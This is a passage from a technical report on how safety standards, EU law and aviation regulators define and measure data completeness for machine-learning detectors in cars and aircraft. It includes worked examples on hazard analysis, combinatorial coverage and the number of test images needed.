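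To see how this might work, imagine an automated car that drives at up to 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. The car needs half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road. Its stopping distance is

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres.

The detector must therefore find a pedestrian at least 60 metres away. The team writes down what it intends the data to be, "enough correctly labelled images of pedestrians at night", and applies the guide words:

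| Guide word | Problem with the data | Effect on the vehicle | Dataset requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | There are no images of pedestrians at night because the recording crews worked in the daytime | The detector misses a pedestrian in the dark and the car does not brake | The development data and the verification data each contain at least N images of pedestrians at night |
| Less | There are too few distant pedestrians on unlit roads because the crews recorded in a city centre | The detector finds a pedestrian only 30 metres away and the car brakes too late | There are at least N images for each 10-metre band up to 60 metres, separately for lit and unlit roads |
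| Wrong | The labellers overlooked pedestrians in dark clothes | The detector learns to treat such pedestrians as background and the car does not brake | A second labeller checks every night image against the data from the car's laser scanner |

The word "less" is the most useful here. If the detector finds the pedestrian only at 30 metres, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to brake, has 20 metres left, and hits the pedestrian at about 56 km/h. From analysing the collision, the team learns that distance and street lighting matter, though the phrase "pedestrians at night" mentions neither, and gets a figure of 60 metres that it can defend.

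Counting images does not reveal wrong labels. A dataset may contain thousands of suitable images, but if labellers overlooked the same kind of pedestrian in both the training and test data, the test results will be misleading. The test will count the detection of an unlabelled pedestrian as a false positive and will not penalise a detector for missing one.

The guide words don't supply the number N. The team could train the detector on increasing numbers of night images and see where the miss rate stops falling, although that rate might still be too high. Abbaspour and colleagues note that HAZOP is qualitative, takes a lot of work and relies on expert judgement. They discuss three other methods alongside it:

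- In fault tree analysis, the team starts from a known hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and works back to causes such as a lack of examples. It can attach probabilities to the causes, but it needs to know the hazard beforehand.
- In failure mode and effects analysis, the team starts from a failure in the data, such as a wrong label, and works forward to its effects. It may miss failures that are dangerous only in combination.
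- In system-theoretic process analysis, the team looks for unsafe interactions across the whole system, including the training process. This tends to produce many scenarios that are difficult to prioritise.

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods together. They compare the methods' general strengths and weaknesses, so a team with a limited budget cannot tell from this comparison which method would uncover the most gaps in its own data.

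### Starting from operating conditions instead

The most detailed public example of PAS 8800 in use is one Hawkins wrote for the British Standards Institution. It uses the same stop-sign detector as the AMLAS paper and almost the same five data requirements. The team has about 52,000 German images in 43 classes and sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing. It simulates fog with simple mathematical models and rain and glare with generative AI, then inspects a random sample of the AI-generated images.

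Hawkins says the example does not address every requirement in PAS 8800, and the safety analysis of the dataset is among the parts he leaves out. The completeness requirement comes directly from the same list of six operating conditions as in the AMLAS paper. The example therefore shows how to fit an AMLAS argument into the new framework, but it offers little help with the part that differs most from AMLAS.

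One hazard Hawkins describes is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into the junction. The detector must work up to 80 metres away, but distance is not on the list of conditions. A dataset could therefore contain every viable combination of rain, fog and the other listed conditions, yet show every sign from 20 metres. At 80 metres, a sign covers about a sixteenth as many pixels. The analysis would probably add distance to the list, because an engineer who starts by asking how the car could fail to stop in time would think of it almost immediately.

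Another hazard is that the car brakes for a stop sign that does not exist. Hawkins mentions that the detector might mistake a tree or an advertising board for a sign. None of the five data requirements covers images of trees or advertising boards. Extending the list of conditions in the same way would not add them, because the list describes the circumstances in which a sign appears, so images without signs need a separate requirement.

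Starting from conditions also has advantages. A team that lists every combination will look for slightly damaged signs in light fog with the sun at 30 degrees, which people in a HAZOP meeting probably wouldn't mention. Such cases matter because neural networks sometimes fail on images that people find easy. The team also knows when it has finished, whereas a HAZOP ends when the participants run out of ideas or time. But the list doesn't show which combinations are dangerous, so the team may spend as much on harmless ones as on deadly ones.

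SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system described earlier, illustrates why a team might want both. Construction workers were on its list of pedestrian types, so checking the development data separately against that list would have exposed their absence. To understand why the gap mattered, the team would also have had to consider hazards, specifically what the safety cage does with a pedestrian unlike any in the development data.

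Abbaspour and colleagues describe a lifecycle that combines the two approaches. The team first maps the operational design domain to data requirements, then adds further requirements through safety analysis. For the stop-sign detector, a team could start with the six conditions, add distance after considering the hazards, and count the images again. The work grows quickly, since adding eight distance bands multiplies the number of combinations by eight. The hazard analysis could also help the team decide which combinations to leave out.

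### The assurance argument in clause 8

All this work has to go into an argument that the system is acceptably safe, the subject of clause 8. Only the clause's headings are public. They cover the context of the argument, the categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the finished argument. In the ISO draft of August 2024, the annex with an example argument had sections on confidence arguments, with one example each for an assumption, an inference and an item of evidence.

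A trade-press article by All About Industries gives examples of the evidence: requirements, architecture, datasets, test results, safeguards that work while the car is driving, and monitoring in operation. It also warns against relying on a single figure, such as 99.9% accuracy in recognising pedestrians. At 30 frames per second, that would mean a wrong result about every 33 seconds on average. The danger depends on whether the errors are scattered over many pedestrians or concentrated on a few.

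Quantitative targets and qualitative arguments have to work together because a measured rate applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose the target is to miss at most 1% of pedestrians at night, and the detector misses 0.5% in the test. Suppose also that 2% of real encounters happen in conditions that the test data lacks, and that the detector misses half of those pedestrians. The true miss rate is then

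0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.49%,

which is above the target. The test cannot reveal this. The team needs an argument, largely qualitative, that such conditions are rare or that the detector copes with them, and the hazard analysis and the list of conditions provide material for it.

The target itself can also be wrong. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that no such translation is available for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in certain conditions but can ask a human to take over.

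The stop-sign detector shows how badly this translation can go wrong. Its target is to detect signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. One detector might miss every sign in a random 5% of frames, leaving the car plenty of other frames in which to notice each sign. Another might detect 95 out of 100 signs in every frame where they appear and never detect the other five. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, both detectors meet the target, but the second would let the car drive past one stop sign in twenty.

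## How European law and aviation guidance qualify the word "complete"

Car makers can choose whether to follow AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800, but the European Union's AI Act is law. One of its articles requires the data behind certain AI systems to be "complete", with several qualifications. European aviation regulators also have objectives for the completeness of data, and they commissioned researchers to find out how to assess it.

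Article 10 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help run a power grid or screen job applicants. It does not apply directly to the stop-sign detector, because for cars and aircraft the Act only requires the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries. The detector is still a good test of Article 10's wording, since future vehicle rules may use the same wording.

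### Article 10(3) phrase by phrase

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have required datasets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, without qualification. No team working on an open-world problem could have complied, and lawmakers later softened the wording. According to the Commission's *Article 10* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, training, validation and testing datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete ...".

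The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the organisation responsible for the system) intends and describes in its documents. The provider therefore sets the standard that its own data has to meet. If the provider has no images of snow, it can leave snow out of the purpose, much as a car maker can leave snow out of the operational design domain (ODD).

Paragraph 4 limits this freedom a little. The data must take into account the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the purpose requires. For example, a company that trains a stop-sign detector on German images and sells it in Ireland could not ignore which side of the road the signs stand on.

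The law sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". Datasets must also have "appropriate statistical properties", which again have to be judged by somebody who knows the application. The more consequential provision is that datasets may meet these standards individually or in combination, so a team whose test set deliberately consists of hard cases can use another dataset to supply the ordinary ones.

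But judging data sets in combination could also excuse a dangerous gap. SMIRK's verification data included a construction worker, but its development data included none. A provider could call such data complete in combination. A regulator could reply that the intended purpose requires workers in the training images, but paragraph 3 does not settle the dispute.

Article 10(3) requires data to be complete "to the best extent possible", which makes completeness partly a matter of effort. Suppose two teams have identical datasets with no images of heavy rain. One team could have recorded some in a week but did not. The other could not get any before its deadline and documented its attempts. The second team has a much stronger case under Article 10(3), although a detector trained on its data is no safer.

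The phrase also sets no acceptable level of risk. The best possible dataset on children running into the road might still be too small to train a safe detector. But "possible" is a strict standard if taken literally, because a rich company can nearly always collect one more image, and Article 10 gives no rule for when a team may stop collecting.

People who restate the requirement often lose its qualifications. The European Commission's non-binding summary, placed above the article, simply calls for datasets to be "free of errors". The appliedAI Institute's *Data quality*, a guide for engineers, lists "complete" without qualification. DIN, the German standards body, makes a subtler mistake in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a specification for test datasets. One heading is "Freedom from errors (to the best extent possible) and Completeness", which applies the qualifying phrase only to errors.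 In the law, the phrase comes before both terms and most naturally covers both. A reviewer who works from these restatements could demand the unqualified completeness that lawmakers removed from the requirement in 2024.

### What a provider has to show, and when

The evidence comes mainly from paragraph 2, which lists practices for managing data. A provider must address the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and what the team assumes the data measures. It must also assess whether it has enough suitable data and look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, extends the quality standard to labels (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu).

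The last practice on the list comes closest to a claim about tolerable gaps. It requires the provider to identify data gaps or shortcomings "that prevent compliance with this Regulation" and work out how to address them. This is narrower than the AMLAS requirement that a team show which areas are empty and argue that each is harmless. A provider that has privately decided a gap is harmless could reason that it doesn't prevent compliance, and so leave it unrecorded under Article 10. A reviewer could not then question that decision, so a careful provider should also record the gaps it considers harmless.

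None of this is enforceable yet. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products (European Commission, 2025). The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus amended other parts of Article 10 but did not change paragraph 3.

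Providers will need the time, because prEN 18284, the standard that should explain paragraph 3, is still a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, its scope includes measures and a method for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page gives a start date of 5 September 2024. In June 2025, the convenor of the responsible working group compared the draft with the law in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025).

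Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. If the final standard contains a weak measure of completeness, a provider could satisfy that measure with a poor dataset and still be presumed to comply.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, publishes its machine learning guidance in a concept paper. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA extends the V-model that engineers usually follow into a W by adding steps for managing data, training the model and independently verifying both.

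EASA treats completeness and representativeness as separate objectives. Completeness is about whether the data covers the ODD of the learned component, and representativeness is about whether the data resembles what the component will meet in operation. Improving one can harm the other. Suppose a dangerous kind of icing occurs on one flight in 10,000, and a team picks 5,000 flights at random. The sample is representative by design, but the chance that it contains no such flight is

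(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

The team can cover icing by adding 200 flights with it, but icing then appears in almost 4% of the data, hundreds of times its real frequency. A team may well need both data that covers rare conditions and data that matches their real frequency, and should state which objective each dataset serves.

Regulators look for evidence in proportion to the risk. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and how representative the datasets are. The suggested question closest to completeness is whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, though the word itself does not appear in any of the questions.

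EASA does not prescribe how to meet its objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls how to meet them an open question and proposes a way to derive the component's operational design domain (ODD). Developers first describe how and where people will operate the whole system and which functions it needs, then work out the conditions the learned component will face. A reviewer can then trace each condition to something in the operation. But if the description omits night flights, the ODD will probably omit them too.

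On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, as a step towards a formal rule. The notice responds to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 10, so the Act's data requirements reach aviation through it. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, is based on the second issue of the concept paper.

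According to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), EASA allowed three months for comments on its first proposal and planned a second for 2026. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference included the first proposal but not a second. It also included a proposed third issue of the concept paper, dated 3 June. According to EASA (2026), that issue extends the guidance to more advanced automation and to techniques such as reinforcement learning, and comments were due by 12 August.

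Industry is writing a standard alongside the regulator. SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are developing it together, so it has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee dates from 2019 and put a draft out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. An applicant who wants to cite a finished industry standard for aviation data may therefore have to wait.

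### What happened when researchers tried to measure completeness

EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP to find practical methods for its objectives, including completeness and representativeness. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. In the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), they describe three test cases:

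- Speech recognition for air traffic control. The system transcribes controllers' instructions and should get no more than 10% of words wrong, whatever the noise, accent or speed of speech. The accents include French and Chinese.
- Visual inspection of aircraft. The system looks for damage such as dents and lightning strikes, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- ACAS Xu, which keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Here a neural network has to reproduce existing tables that give a response for each listed combination of inputs.

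ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case for completeness because it has finite tables, which nobody has for dents or stop signs. A team can include every table entry in the data and test the network on each one. It still has to consider inputs that fall between the entries.

The consortium first broke the problem into more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed over 80 references. They then tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets to check that they worked, moved to larger datasets they knew well, and finally applied the relevant methods to the aviation cases. They tested academic methods, which they had to program themselves, and commercial tools.

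Few methods were useless, and the MLEAP Consortium call the overall results encouraging. But most of the methods were designed for other purposes and did not directly measure either property. None could isolate even a subset of the influencing factors, so the team could not tell from a bad result exactly what was wrong with its data. The speech experiments used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a recording, and produced nothing helpful. The consortium conclude that no method is enough on its own and that experts have to interpret the results carefully.

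A single completeness score may not be enough to satisfy a regulator. If a tool reports 92% completeness, an expert still has to work out what the other 8% consists of and whether it matters for safety.

The consortium recommends relying on both the ODD and the trained model. The team uses the ODD to decide what data to collect before training, then uses the trained model to find where that data was inadequate. If the model performs badly on dents in poor light, for example, the team can add such images, in a cycle similar to validation in ISO/PAS 8800. Completeness then depends partly on the model, since a dataset that is adequate for one network may be inadequate for another. The team can also only find gaps that show up in the data it tries the model on.

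### Why a dataset with no missing values can still be incomplete

Data specialists have used "complete" in another sense for a long time. To them, a customer database is incomplete if some customers have no postcode. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), also known as ISO/IEC 5259-2, classes completeness as an inherent characteristic of data, alongside accuracy, consistency, credibility and currentness. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the European edition. The most familiar measure of this kind of completeness is

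value completeness = entries filled in ÷ entries expected.

Suppose the stop-sign team has 10,000 images and records ten fields for each: the label, the six conditions on its list, and the time, place and camera. If the team fills in all 100,000 expected entries, value completeness is 100%, even if every image shows an undamaged sign at noon on a clear, dry day. With three levels for each condition, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations, and such a dataset would contain only one of them.

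Conversely, another team could have images of all 729 combinations on the list but no record of the time, place or camera. Its coverage would be 100% but its value completeness only 70%, so we can't predict either figure from the other.

Missing values still matter, since images without labels can be useless for training. But a team can raise value completeness without adding information, by filling empty fields with guesses. The appliedAI Institute's guide to Article 10(3) sensibly makes detecting and handling missing or incomplete data its first practical step. An engineer who stops there, however, could report 100% completeness for a dataset that contains no examples of rain.

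The table compares the meanings of "complete" in these texts and in the two frameworks described earlier.

| Text | Wording or idea | Complete relative to | Who judges | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Data is sufficient for the model's requirements, and completeness is one of four properties | The team's list of dimensions of variation | The team, then reviewers of the safety case | Justification report, data log and validation results |
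| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data covers all required elements | The defined input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible perturbations | The team, then whoever evaluates the assurance argument | Safety analysis of the dataset, traceable requirements, verification and validation |
| AI Act, Article 10(3) | Complete "to the best extent possible" | The intended purpose | The provider, an outside body for some systems, and market authorities | Data management practices, including work on gaps that prevent compliance |
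| EASA guidance | Completeness and representativeness are separate objectives | The ODD of the learned component | The aviation authority | Evidence on selection, labelling and verification, by methods the applicant chooses |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Completeness is an inherent characteristic of data | The entries the dataset should contain | Whoever measures the data | Data quality measures, such as a count of missing values |

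## Measuring coverage of an attribute list

A dataset can have every field filled in and still contain no images of rain. To find such gaps, a team compares the dataset with an attribute list, which sets out the conditions that matter, such as rain and glare, and divides each into levels. A cell is a combination of one level from each attribute. Coverage is the share of cells, or of smaller combinations of levels, for which the dataset has at least a required number of images. A dataset with 100% coverage is complete relative to the list.

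People choose the attributes, so the list may omit an important one. Even if the list omits nothing important, two teams can get very different coverage scores from the same images.

### From single levels to cells

The stop-sign list has six attributes. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each (none, low, medium and high for rain and fog; none or an angle of 0, 30 or 60 for glare). Ambient light, obscuration and damage have three levels each. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations of levels, or cells. Paterson and colleagues record one level of each attribute for every image, so each image belongs to exactly one cell. For example, one of their sample images has low rain, no fog and a glare angle of 60.

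The number of cells grows quickly as the list gets longer. The AMLAS road-sign example described earlier, with 43 classes of sign, has 16,856 cells. Covering all 43 classes under every combination of conditions on the stop-sign list would require 43 × 1,728 = 74,304 cells. Hawkins uses about 52,000 German images for his ISO/PAS 8800 example. With that many images, at least 30% of the 74,304 cells would be empty even if no two images shared a cell.

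A team could instead count single levels. The stop-sign list has only 21, and four images could show them all, but counting levels separately would miss rare combinations. DataEval's *Coverage*, a documentation page for a dataset-checking tool, gives the example of a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson also account for combinations in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, where they define completeness partly by whether suitable combinations of features are present.

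### Counting pairs and triples

Software testers have a compromise between levels and cells, called *t*-way combinatorial coverage. They choose a small number *t* and count combinations of levels from any *t* attributes:

*t*-way coverage = *t*-way combinations in the dataset ÷ *t*-way combinations that are possible.

For the pairwise case, *t* = 2. The stop-sign list has three attributes with four levels and three with three levels. Two four-level attributes give 16 pairs of levels, a four-level and a three-level attribute give 12, and two three-level attributes give 9. There are 3, 9 and 3 such choices of attributes, so the total is

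3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 183 pairs.

Each image shows 15 pairs, one for every choice of two attributes. The team still needs at least 16 images, because an image can show only one of the 16 combinations of rain and fog. Eighteen carefully chosen images can cover all 183 pairs.

| What the data must contain | Number of combinations | Minimum number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Every level | 21 | 4 |
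| Every pair of levels | 183 | at least 16 |
| Every triple of levels | 847 | at least 64 |
| Every cell | 1,728 | 1,728 |

Those 18 images would give 100% pairwise coverage but fill only about 1% of the cells. A figure of "100% coverage" in a safety case is therefore almost meaningless without the value of *t*.

Full cell coverage makes no assumption about which attributes interact, since it includes every combination of the listed attributes. Pairwise coverage assumes that failures depend on at most two attributes. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, give this some support by citing earlier research in which most faults in ordinary software came from interactions among two, three or four components. Combinations also matter on the road. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve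 AI/ML Training Data Sets*, quote a failure in which a camera did not recognise a white truck against its background.

A test with full pairwise coverage could easily miss a failure that depends on three attributes. Suppose the stop-sign detector fails only when a severely damaged sign, light rain and low sun occur together. The levels of damage, rain and glare can combine in 48 ways, and 18 images can show at most 18 of them.

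Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many faults in ordinary software are deterministic, so a tester needs to try the bad combination only once. But a learned model is trained on repeated examples, and a single image of a combination may have no noticeable effect on it. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) therefore extended coverage measures to include how often each combination occurs.

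### Asking for more images of important combinations

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) includes the required number of images in its coverage measure. Experts give each attribute level a weight. For any *k* attributes, the number of images in the dataset with each combination of their levels must be at least the product of those levels' weights.

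Suppose the stop-sign team gives heavy rain a weight of 5, darkness a weight of 4 and everything else a weight of 1. With *k* = 2, the team needs 5 × 4 = 20 images of heavy rain in the dark, 5 of heavy rain with minor damage and 1 of light rain with minor damage. If it has 8 images of heavy rain in the dark, it gets credit for 8 out of 20, while ordinary pairwise coverage would count the pair as covered. Images beyond the required number earn no credit, so the team can't improve its score by adding thousands of images of dry roads at noon.

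The method requires covering far fewer combinations than filling every cell. Twenty attributes with three levels each make 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 cells but only 1,710 pairs. Cheng and colleagues count 10,260 triples, which seems to be a slip, since 1,140 choices of three attributes with 27 combinations each make 30,780, a number that is still manageable.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrated the method on a detector for cars ahead, with six attributes such as the weather and the number of lanes. Starting from five images, their program chose six more to generate in a simulator. The eleven images covered all 69 possible pairs but at most 11 of the 72 possible cells. They tracked the growth in coverage but did not report how well a detector performed on these images or after training on them.

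Projection coverage assumes that no more than *k* attributes interact in a way that matters. Multiplying the weights also assumes that the product reflects the combined effect of the conditions, but heavy rain in the dark might be far worse than the product indicates, or no worse than heavy rain in daylight. Cheng and colleagues assume that experts will propose largely independent conditions, whereas Hawkins and colleagues warn that the dimensions of variation are not independent. Fog, for example, is more common at some times of day than others, so images from ordinary driving will fill some combinations many times over and leave others empty.

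### Comparing the test data with the training data

Set-difference coverage doesn't need a list of everything possible. It compares the combinations in two datasets, such as the training set *S* and the test set *T*:

set difference of *T* from *S* = combinations in *T* but not in *S* ÷ combinations in *T*.

Suppose the stop-sign test images contain 150 of the 183 pairs, and 12 of those 150 never occur in the training images. The set difference is 12 ÷ 150 = 8%. A low percentage means that few of the pairs in the test are new to the model, which helps its performance but makes the test less demanding.

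The share of missing pairs depends on which dataset is checked against the other. If the training images contain 170 pairs and share 138 of them with the test images, then 32 of the 170 (19%) are missing from the test images. A safety case should specify which comparison it reports.

If neither dataset has any images of heavy rain in the dark, that pair has no effect on either result. The measure can therefore show that a test set goes beyond the training data, but not that the two together cover the operational design domain. Like pairwise coverage, it considers only interactions among *t* attributes. Teams who use it to predict errors assume that a model is more likely to fail on a combination missing from its training data.

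### How cut-points change the score

Rain and glare vary continuously, so someone has to decide where one level ends and the next begins. For example, an attribute list might cover sun elevations from 0 to 60 degrees, and ten images might show the sun at 2, 5, 8, 12, 14, 18, 33, 36, 41 and 58 degrees above the horizon.

| Division of the range | Levels with an image | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels, cut at 20 and 40 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
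| Three levels, cut at 20 and 30 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Six levels of 10 degrees | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Twelve levels of 5 degrees | 8 of 12 | 67% |

The images and the gap between 18 and 33 degrees are the same wherever a team puts the cuts. A team that wanted a good score could put them at 20 and 40 degrees and not report the gap.

Letting an algorithm choose the cuts can make this worse. Cody and Freeman group each feature's values into five clusters. In an experiment with handwritten digits, described below, the researchers divide the images into four equal groups by how much ink they contain. This is convenient for research, but it guarantees that every level contains data. If all of a team's rain images showed drizzle, the algorithm would divide them into light, medium and heavy drizzle, and the data would count as covering all three levels.

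The cuts are better placed where the detector's behaviour or the danger changes. In the illustrative fog test described earlier, the detector's score fell below 0.90 once fog exceeded 0.5 on the tool's scale. If "medium fog" ran from 0.4 to 0.7, a team could fill that level with images at 0.45 and never test the range where the detector fails; a cut at 0.5 would prevent this.

The levels also need clear boundaries. The stop-sign list has levels for no obscuration, 10% obscuration and 50% obscuration, so two people could put a sign that is 30% hidden in different cells.

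### How many images a cell needs

One image in a cell is very weak evidence. A detector that misses half of all signs in those conditions would still have an even chance of finding the sign in that image.

The stop-sign detector may miss at most 5% of signs. If its true miss rate in a cell were 5%, the chance that it would make no errors on *n* independent images is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, where it is about 4.9%. So 59 error-free images support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate in that cell is under 5%. For every cell, the team needs

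59 × 1,728 = 101,952 images.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the detector never makes a mistake. A good detector with a miss rate of 1% would make at least one error on 59 images about 45% of the time, so the team would need more images for roughly 770 cells. Allowing one error in a cell, for example, requires 93 images.

The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately. A detector that missed exactly 5% of signs everywhere would pass the test in about 84 of the 1,728 cells by luck. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, the team could require 204 error-free images in each, or about 350,000 in total.

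Testing pairs takes fewer images. The combinations of rain and fog require at least 16 × 59 = 944 images, and the team can choose them to cover many other pairs too. But the 59 images of heavy rain with dense fog are spread over 108 cells. If the cells are equally common and the detector always fails in one of them, its miss rate for the pair is only about 0.9%. The team could correctly conclude that the pair meets the 5% limit and overlook a cell where the detector always fails.

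These calculations apply to test images. There is no similar formula for how many training images a cell needs, because that depends on the model and on how much it learns from neighbouring cells.

In practice, tools use simpler thresholds. DataEval measures similarity on image embeddings, requires 20 similar images by default and suggests a minimum of 20 to 50. As test evidence, 20 error-free images would support only a miss rate below about 14%. By default, the tool also treats the most isolated 1% of images as uncovered regardless of the dataset's quality, so the other 99% is not evidence of good coverage. Because it looks for images with too few neighbours, it cannot flag a condition that has no images.

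All of this assumes that the images are independent. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 59 frames in about two seconds, all of them of the same sign in the same rain. If the detector finds the sign in one frame, it will probably find it in the next. Statisticians often approximate the effective number of independent images as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of frames, *m* the number of frames of each sign and ρ the correlation between results for the same sign. Ten signs with 60 frames each make 600 frames. If ρ is 0.9, they are worth about 11 independent images. Teams should therefore count separate signs, preferably from separate drives, and give that number next to the number of frames.

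### Whether coverage predicts performance

Researchers have mostly tested this on handwritten digits, small tables of data and aerial photographs, and it is unclear how well their results apply to stop signs.

The most detailed experiment is by Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether that digit has a closed loop, the amount of ink, and the image's region in a map that another neural network computed. An image counts as covered if the training data contains all six pairs of its attribute levels.

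| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the rotated images that are new | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on uncovered images, so a tester with a limited budget should probably try those early. But covered images were far from safe. At 15 degrees, only 161 images were uncovered, and more than nine in ten of the errors were on covered images. At 90 degrees, the network read only 21% of the covered images correctly.

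The share of new pairs also stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy collapsed. Cody and colleagues emphasise the opposite set difference, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, which rose steadily from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. However, this correlation disappeared when they left out the computed map, which they had added because ink and loops hardly change when a digit rotates. The correlation therefore depended on an attribute they chose because they knew what would vary.

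The paper also compares a network trained on digits at 15 degrees with one trained on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, testing both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The network with broader training had fewer uncovered test images (232, compared with 1,337) and did better on the covered ones (85%, compared with 75%). But it also had 12,000 training images, compared with 9,000, and a third of the test images were at 30 degrees, an angle included only in its training set. From the paper's numbers, 4,000 of the 30,000 test images seem to have been in that training set. Coverage may therefore explain little of the improvement.

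Filling gaps didn't always help. When Cody and colleagues retrained the upright network on uncovered images alone, its accuracy on rotated digits did not improve. Mixing 50 or 100 uncovered images into a random sample lowered the best accuracy. Adding images from the surrounding regions worked better, which suggests that adding a few unusual images to each empty cell isn't enough.

Cody and Freeman looked for a more general pattern in six public datasets, including ones on wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three kinds of classifier on each dataset, with ten random splits, and calculated the set difference once for the test samples the classifier got right and once for those it got wrong. The two results differed in almost every case, which they take as evidence that coverage can be used to predict errors.

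Another explanation is that the groups had different sizes. The study measured how many of the training data's combinations were missing from each group, and a smaller group will lack more combinations whatever it contains. On the rice data, a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 700 test samples right and 60 wrong. The unequal sizes would also explain why the difference grew with accuracy and almost vanished for the yeast classifier with 48% accuracy, whose two groups were nearly equal in size. The study would be more convincing if it compared groups of the same size.

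Aerial photographs are closer to the stop-sign problem. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides also called *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, describe models that detect aircraft in California. The northern images covered 98% of the combinations in the southern images, but the southern images covered only 88% of those in the northern images. As coverage would suggest, a model trained in the south did worse in the north, but a model trained in the north had no such drop in the south. But this is a single pair of regions, and the coverage figures had an even chance of matching the direction by luck.

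The slides also describe an experiment on another set of aircraft images, RarePlanes, in which the team deliberately excluded certain conditions from the training data. Coverage in the training data had a statistically significant effect on precision for landscape type (p = 0.0002), hour of day (p = 0.003) and image resolution (p = 0.03), but not for camera viewing angle (p = 0.64) or season (p = 0.15). Deliberately excluding conditions is a better design than comparing two regions, but the slides do not give the effect sizes. A coverage score that counts every attribute equally would weight a gap in viewing angles as heavily as a gap in landscapes.

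In a pilot study published in 2025, Lanus and colleagues tested the effect of how often combinations of features appear in a dataset, as well as whether they appear at all. They trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on a public dataset and varied how unevenly it represented the combinations. Greater imbalance sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. If this holds for image detectors, a team can't assume that evening out the number of examples in each cell will make the detector safer, and will have to test each change.

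### Justifying an empty cell

Some cells will stay empty, and the team has to justify leaving them empty. It can argue that the combination is impossible, that it is outside the operational design domain, or that the gap is harmless.

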